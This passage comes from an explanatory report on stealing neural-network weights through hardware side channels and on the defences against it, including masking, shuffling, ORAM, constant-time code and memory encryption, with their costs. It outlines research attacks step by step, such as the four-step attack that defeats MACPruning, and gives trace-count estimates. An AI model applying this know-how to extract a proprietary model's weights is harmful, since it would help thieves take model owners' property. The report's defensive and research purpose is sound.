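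His own DeepSteal attack supports the idea, since it used the top bits of the weights to make a copy of ResNet-18 nearly as accurate as the original. But the kinds of coarse information he lists differ greatly in size. A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion signs, and measuring them one at a time poses much the same problem of scale as before. The share of zeros in each layer is only a few dozen numbers, which are much easier to find but rule out very few of the possible networks.

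An attacker also has to combine coarse information with training data, and Rakin acknowledges that the attacker may not have any. For a language model, the data and computing needed to finish the training could be most of the expense the attacker hoped to avoid.

An attacker can also aim to recover just the early layers completely. The attacker can tell roughly where extraction starts to fail, because the best guess for a weight no longer stands out clearly from the other guesses. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point and trained the rest on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. When they had recovered more layers, they needed fewer pictures to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. Adversarial examples made with the copy also fooled the original more often.

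This is probably the most practical use of an incomplete attack on an image network, although the extracted layers came from the noise-free simulation. The result was also compared with a network trained from scratch, but a thief could start from a free, already trained network, which might provide equally useful early layers without any measurements.

### Stealing only the fine-tuning

A company that adapts a public language model with LoRA has relatively few secret weights, as *Kraken* points out. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to an original table of weights, W:

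new table = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a common setting, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 32,768 weights, less than 1% as many. At six minutes each, recovering these weights would take 137 days on one machine, or about a day and a half on 100 machines.

The six-minute figure comes from an image network. For a language model, *Kraken* describes testing up to 2<sup>44</sup> combinations for each weight as feasible, given enough computing power. That seems optimistic without a much more efficient method, because at BarraCUDA's speed of about 35,000 candidates in six minutes, the search would take more than 5,000 years on one machine for a single weight.

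The company can also add BA to W before it deploys the model, so that the chip never handles the two small tables separately. The attacker would then have to measure weights in the full-sized table, but would know roughly what each one is, because it is usually close to its public value.

A LoRA update is also much cheaper to produce than the original model, so stealing one saves less money. It would be most valuable to a thief if it were trained on data that nobody else has, such as a company's private records.

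### Has anyone stolen weights this way?

Rakin's overview of the field and the study by Qaiss and colleagues describe only attacks by researchers, and neither mentions a real theft of weights through a side channel. This suggests that specialists know of no public case, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone who buys a camera that runs the network and measures it at home leaves nothing in the manufacturer's logs, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. The manufacturer might find out only if the thief sold a product whose network made the same unusual mistakes as the original.

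## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some side channels can be closed with little overhead. A program can read the same addresses and take the same time whatever the weights are, and an accelerator can encrypt its memory securely while losing less than 1% of its speed. Power and electromagnetic measurements are much harder to defend against, because the chip has to do its arithmetic in a different way. The strongest defences can increase a chip's size or energy use several times, and researchers have tested them mainly on small or simplified networks.

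### Fixed patterns for addresses and timing

An oblivious program accesses the same sequence of memory addresses whatever its weights and inputs, so the addresses reveal nothing secret. *TENNOR* (2026) defines obliviousness as a memory access pattern that depends only on public information, such as the length of the input. An ordinary dense network already meets this definition if its architecture is public, but a network on an accelerator with zero pruning doesn't, because the number of writes depends on which outputs are zero.

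The simplest remedy is to write the zeros to memory like any other value. The chip then loses some of the savings from pruning, but developers can still safely remove unimportant weights before release.

Activation functions need similar treatment, because the attack on Intel's SGX enclave relied on code that returned early for very large or small numbers. Programmers can avoid this by calculating both results every time and using arithmetic to select one. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues did this for ReLU and four more complicated functions in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026). They replaced slow steps of varying length with a ratio of two polynomials, which takes the same number of operations for any input, and added dummy arithmetic where one path would otherwise finish sooner. The main drawback is that easy inputs now take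 as long as difficult ones.

Careful coding can't remove a timing leak from a circuit that is itself faster for some values, such as Intel's AMX matrix unit. If Intel made the unit always run at the speed it does when no values are zero, multiplications in which half the values are zero would take about 18% longer.

Closing a timing leak can also leave a strong power signal, as it did in the constant-time ReLU that Coqueret and colleagues attacked.

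### Hiding addresses with oblivious RAM

Some programs have to read different addresses for different inputs. For example, a language model looks up a different row of a table for each token. Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, hides which address the program needs by surrounding each real access with dummy accesses and moving the data around.

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Palermo*, describe a common version called RingORAM. It arranges the memory as a tree, with several encrypted blocks of data at each branching point. The processor assigns each real block to a random path through the tree and keeps a private record of the assignments. To read a block, it does the following:

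1. It looks up the block's path and reads one block from every branching point along it. Only one of these is the block it wants, and the others are dummies.
2. It decrypts the real block and discards the dummies.
3. It assigns the real block to a new random path and later writes it back to the tree.

An observer sees a random path each time, even if the program keeps asking for the same data. But for a 16 GB memory, the record of which path each piece of data is assigned to is 2 GB, too much to keep on the processor. The processor has to store it in a second ORAM, which needs a third for its own record. As a result, one ordinary memory access becomes 470 on average with RingORAM, or 576 with the older PathORAM.

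Ye and colleagues designed hardware that handles many of these accesses at once. It was 2.8 times as fast as RingORAM, drew 2.14 watts, and used less than 2% of the area of a recent Intel processor, but it leaves most of the extra memory traffic in place. According to *Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (2019), the overhead must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the memory's size unless the memory can do calculations itself, and the best methods already reach this limit.

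ORAM would be a poor way to protect the weights of a large language model. Reading a 140 GB model through RingORAM would mean moving about 66,000 GB for every token. ORAM would also be pointless for a dense model, which already reads all its weights in a fixed order.

ORAM alone wouldn't stop the zero-pruning attack. It hides the location of each access but not the number, and the attack works by counting writes. The chip would still have to write the zeros or add dummy writes to keep the total constant.

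Adding fake memory traffic without the rest of ORAM has less overhead but is a much weaker defence. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reports that fake traffic only slightly reduced an attacker's accuracy in working out the sequence of layers.

### Masking: splitting values into random shares

Correlation power analysis works because an attacker who knows the input and guesses a weight can predict the numbers inside the chip. Masking makes those numbers unpredictable. For every inference, the chip uses new random numbers to split a value into parts, called shares, and calculates with each share separately.

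Suppose a chip multiplies an input of 3 by a secret weight of 5. It uses 8-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 256, so that 257 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 255. The chip picks a random number, say 200, as one share. The other share is 3 − 200 = −197, which wraps around to 59. The chip then multiplies each share by 5:

| Random share | Other share | 5 × random share | 5 × other share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
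| 200 | 59 | 232 | 39 | 15 |
| 10 | 249 | 50 | 221 | 15 |
| 77 | 182 | 129 | 142 | 15 |

The total in the last column is always 15, the correct product, but it is shown only as a check. The chip must not add the shares at this stage, because that would produce the number the attacker can predict. Without masking, the chip would handle 15 each time, which has four 1 bits in binary. The masked numbers in the third column have four, three and two 1 bits, and the attacker can't predict these numbers even with the right guess for the weight.

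This simple version fails for a weight of 0, which turns both products into 0 every time. The chip can avoid the problem by splitting the weight as well:

wx = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

Splitting each operand into two shares turns one multiplication into four. With three shares each, it would become nine, so the number of multiplications rises with the square of the number of shares.

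ReLU is difficult because the chip must determine whether the total is negative without adding the shares. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so both products in the table's last row are negative, although their total is positive. *MaskedNet* (2019) handles its activation function by converting the shares to a kind that combines by flipping bits instead of adding, then converting them back. These steps need fresh random numbers. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of the CSI NN paper, notes that a true random number generator takes up a lot of chip area and reduces speed.

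Floating-point numbers are harder still because they don't wrap around, and large ones lose precision. Suppose a chip hides 0.3 by storing it as two shares, 1000.3 and −1000. The nearest 16-bit floating-point number to 1000.3 is 1000.5, so adding the shares gives 0.5. Using integers avoids this, but the network then has to work with integer weights.

Measured overheads vary a lot, partly because designers can choose between a slower chip and a larger one. *MaskedNet* took 7,248 clock cycles instead of 3,192. *BoMaNet* (2020), the first design to mask every operation in a network, had an overhead of only 3.5% in time but 5.9 times in circuit area. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2022) reports an overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times in area multiplied by delay, depending on the type of adder. *A Threshold Implementation-Based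 Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a real masked chip, with overheads of 64% in area and 5.5 times in energy.

Much of this research uses binarized networks, whose weights are only +1 or −1, so the results may understate the overhead of defending ordinary networks. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a 42% performance improvement over earlier software masking methods, also on binarized networks.

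Masking leaves the information on the chip, split into two shares. An attacker can measure the signal from each share and combine the two, which researchers call a second-order attack. This takes many more traces because combining the measurements also combines their noise. Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to make such attacks harder. *BoMaNet* passed a test with 2 million traces, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since the attack on Nvidia's Jetson Nano used up to 20 million traces for a single weight.

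### Shuffling the order of calculations

The order in which a neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights doesn't change the sum, apart from rounding. Shuffling uses a new random order for every inference, so the attacker doesn't know which part of a trace belongs to which weight.

Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) argue in *BlackJack* that shuffling can delay an attack by centuries. They first recovered every weight of a small unprotected network from 100 traces. With shuffling, they assume that the attacker needs about as many traces as there are possible orders, which is about 10<sup>89</sup> for a neuron with 64 weights.

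That assumption greatly overstates the protection, because the attacker doesn't need to know the order. The multiplication they want falls in any given position in about one trace in 64. Its correlation at that position should drop to roughly a 64th, so the number of traces needed should rise by a factor of about 64<sup>2</sup>, or 4,096. An attack that took 100 traces would take about 410,000, or about seven minutes at the 1,000 traces a second that Ganesan and colleagues assume. This is a rough estimate, and the attack would be harder if the neurons were shuffled too, as Ganesan and colleagues do. But Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, also warn that attackers can generally overcome hiding methods such as shuffling with enough measurements. For a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, they cite an estimate of 47 million measurements, which is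 a large number but far below 10<sup>89</sup>.

Shuffling can also leak the order it produces. The usual method goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To choose that item, the program divides a random number by the number of remaining positions and keeps the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the power used by this division reveals the numbers involved, so an attacker can undo the shuffle.

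Puškáč and colleagues fixed this by disguising the division. Suppose there are seven positions and the random number is 12, so the correct position is the remainder, 5. The program multiplies 12 by a secret number, say 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 14, to get 50. It divides 50 by 7, which leaves 1, and multiplies this by a second secret number, 5, to get the correct position. The secret numbers cancel out because their product, 15, leaves 1 when divided by 7. An attacker who measures the division can learn both the 50 and the 1, but neither reveals the position without the secret numbers. The second multiplication uses a method that needs no division.

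They tested this on a microcontroller with a neuron that has seven inputs. Without protection, an attacker could recover a weight from a few hundred traces. With the repaired shuffle, even 50,000 traces did not reveal its value, although the attack still found its sign. By the estimate above, shuffling seven positions should raise the number of traces needed by a factor of only about 49, so shuffling may work somewhat better than the estimate suggests. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer to run than the unprotected one. An attacker could still count its layers and neurons from the trace.

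*BlackJack* avoids the software leak by shuffling in hardware. It adds 2.46% to the area of a small processor, 3.28% to its power use and 0.56% to its running time. Shuffling therefore adds much less overhead than masking, but a manufacturer would have to build this version into the chip.

### How MACPruning gave itself away

In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, a defence that would reduce computation rather than add to it. In the network's first layer, the chip processes all the pixels of an input image that are classed as important but randomly skips some of the others, so accuracy should suffer little.

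This makes correlation power analysis harder because the same multiplication happens at different times in different traces, and the attacker doesn't know which products the partial sum includes. The number of traces needed should therefore grow exponentially with the number of pixels the chip might skip.

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, noticed that the program has to check whether each pixel is important and then whether to skip it. These checks and the multiplication produce three different patterns in the trace, one for an important pixel, one for an unimportant pixel that the chip processes and one for a pixel that it skips. The attack uses them to undo the defence:

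1. The attacker labels each section of a trace with the pattern it matches best.
2. They set the skipped pixels to zero in their own copy of the input, so that they can predict the partial sums again.
3. They cut out the sections for important pixels and join them together, which lines up the traces.
4. They carry out ordinary correlation power analysis on the result.

Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it on a microcontroller. The first layer had five neurons, and the chip skipped unimportant pixels half the time. The researchers attacked seven 8-bit weights in each neuron, using five sets of 50,000 traces:

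| | Important weights recovered | Unimportant weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No MACPruning | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, new attack | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The new attack did as well as an attack on the unprotected network and missed the same weight. It recovered the unimportant weights by luck, because this processor also leaks a weight during the next multiplication, which for these weights involved an important pixel. In all three cases, the test assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier weights in each neuron correctly. This made the attacker's task easier, but the comparison is fair because the assumption was the same each time.

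Removing the branches from the code would not solve the problem. The attacker could no longer tell important pixels from unimportant ones in a single trace, but could still see which pixels the chip skipped. The chip never skips an important pixel. If it skips an unimportant one half the time, the chance that it processes that pixel in 20 traces in a row is about one in a million. A few dozen traces would therefore be enough to sort the pixels, if the attacker can reliably tell which ones the chip skipped. Casalino and colleagues described this attack but did not test it.

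### Noise, balanced circuits and shielding

Designers can also try to hide the signal. Mohammadi and colleagues describe circuits that add random noise to a chip's power use. This is simple but wastes energy, and an attacker can average the noise out by recording more traces. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs only about four times as many.

A balanced circuit represents each bit with a pair of wires that always carry opposite values, so that a 0 and a 1 use the same power. Horváth and colleagues list this among the hardware defences against power analysis. The design needs extra wiring and logic throughout the chip, and in practice the two wires are never identical.

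A metal enclosure keeps radio signals in, and its only real drawbacks are weight, expense and more difficult cooling. According to *Kraken*, an enclosure would stop attacks that use distant antennas, without masking or shuffling. It would also hinder an attack like ModelSpy, which recovered architectures from up to six metres away. But someone who owns the device can open the enclosure and hold a probe next to the chip, so *Kraken* recommends masking or shuffling against attackers at close range.

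### Protecting memory and buses

Defences against memory attacks have less overhead than defences against power analysis. Error correction stops most Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, but it slows the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, and GPUThor got past it on one type of GPU. Encrypting the buses prevents an attacker from copying the weights on their way to the GPU.

Memory encryption with a version number that changes at every write would stop an interposer from building the dictionary of encrypted values used in the TEE.fail attack. Intel's original SGX enclaves used a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which increased storage and memory traffic by 11%. The processor also has to check that nobody has replaced the data or version numbers with old ones. Hua and colleagues found that general-purpose protection of this kind slowed a neural-network accelerator by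 20% to 30%.

MgX reduced this overhead to less than 1%. An accelerator moves data in large pieces and in a predictable order, so it can compute the version numbers instead of storing them in memory. The weights, for instance, need a new version number only when the owner loads a new model. MgX also attaches a secret code to each piece of data to reveal any change. In principle, this would catch bit flips that error correction misses.

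Manufacturers would have to build version numbers into new server processors. Until then, companies that use current servers have to keep attackers away from the hardware. Model owners can also send weights only to processors on a list of machines they trust, so that an attestation key stolen from any other server is useless.

### Computing without decrypted weights

Secret sharing uses the same idea as masking but puts the shares on different machines, while homomorphic encryption lets a single machine calculate with encrypted weights. Both are still far too slow for most products. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues split a language model with 7 billion weights between three computers, which took about five minutes to produce one token. An answer of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours. The owner also has to trust that the operators of the three computers won't combine their shares,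 so renting all three from the same cloud provider would make little sense.

Homomorphic encryption is faster on smaller models. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to run a version of BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, in 37.3 seconds on GPUs. But the system encrypts only the customer's input, so someone measuring the server could still attack the weights. Encrypting the weights too would make each multiplication require more computation.

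### What developers and chip makers do in practice

The best-known advice for AI companies is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including side-channel attacks and interception of electromagnetic emissions. It recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting who can use them and adopting confidential computing. To resist the most capable governments, it proposes new hardware that would store the weights and run the model without ever releasing the weights, much as banks use sealed modules to protect cryptographic keys. Such hardware would need masking or a similar defence to resist an attacker who can measure it.

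Developers have concentrated on more ordinary kinds of theft. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its models in May 2025, it described more than 100 measures, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work well against someone who copies the files, because copying out a 140 GB model at 1 MB per second would take 39 hours, which gives the company time to notice. They don't stop an attacker who uses a probe, because the recordings never pass through the company's network.

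Chip makers have mostly extended encryption to more of the hardware and left their customers to prevent physical measurements. A camera manufacturer can't do that once it has sold the camera. Shuffling is probably the most affordable protection for such a device, and the manufacturer can add it in software if the processor has spare capacity.
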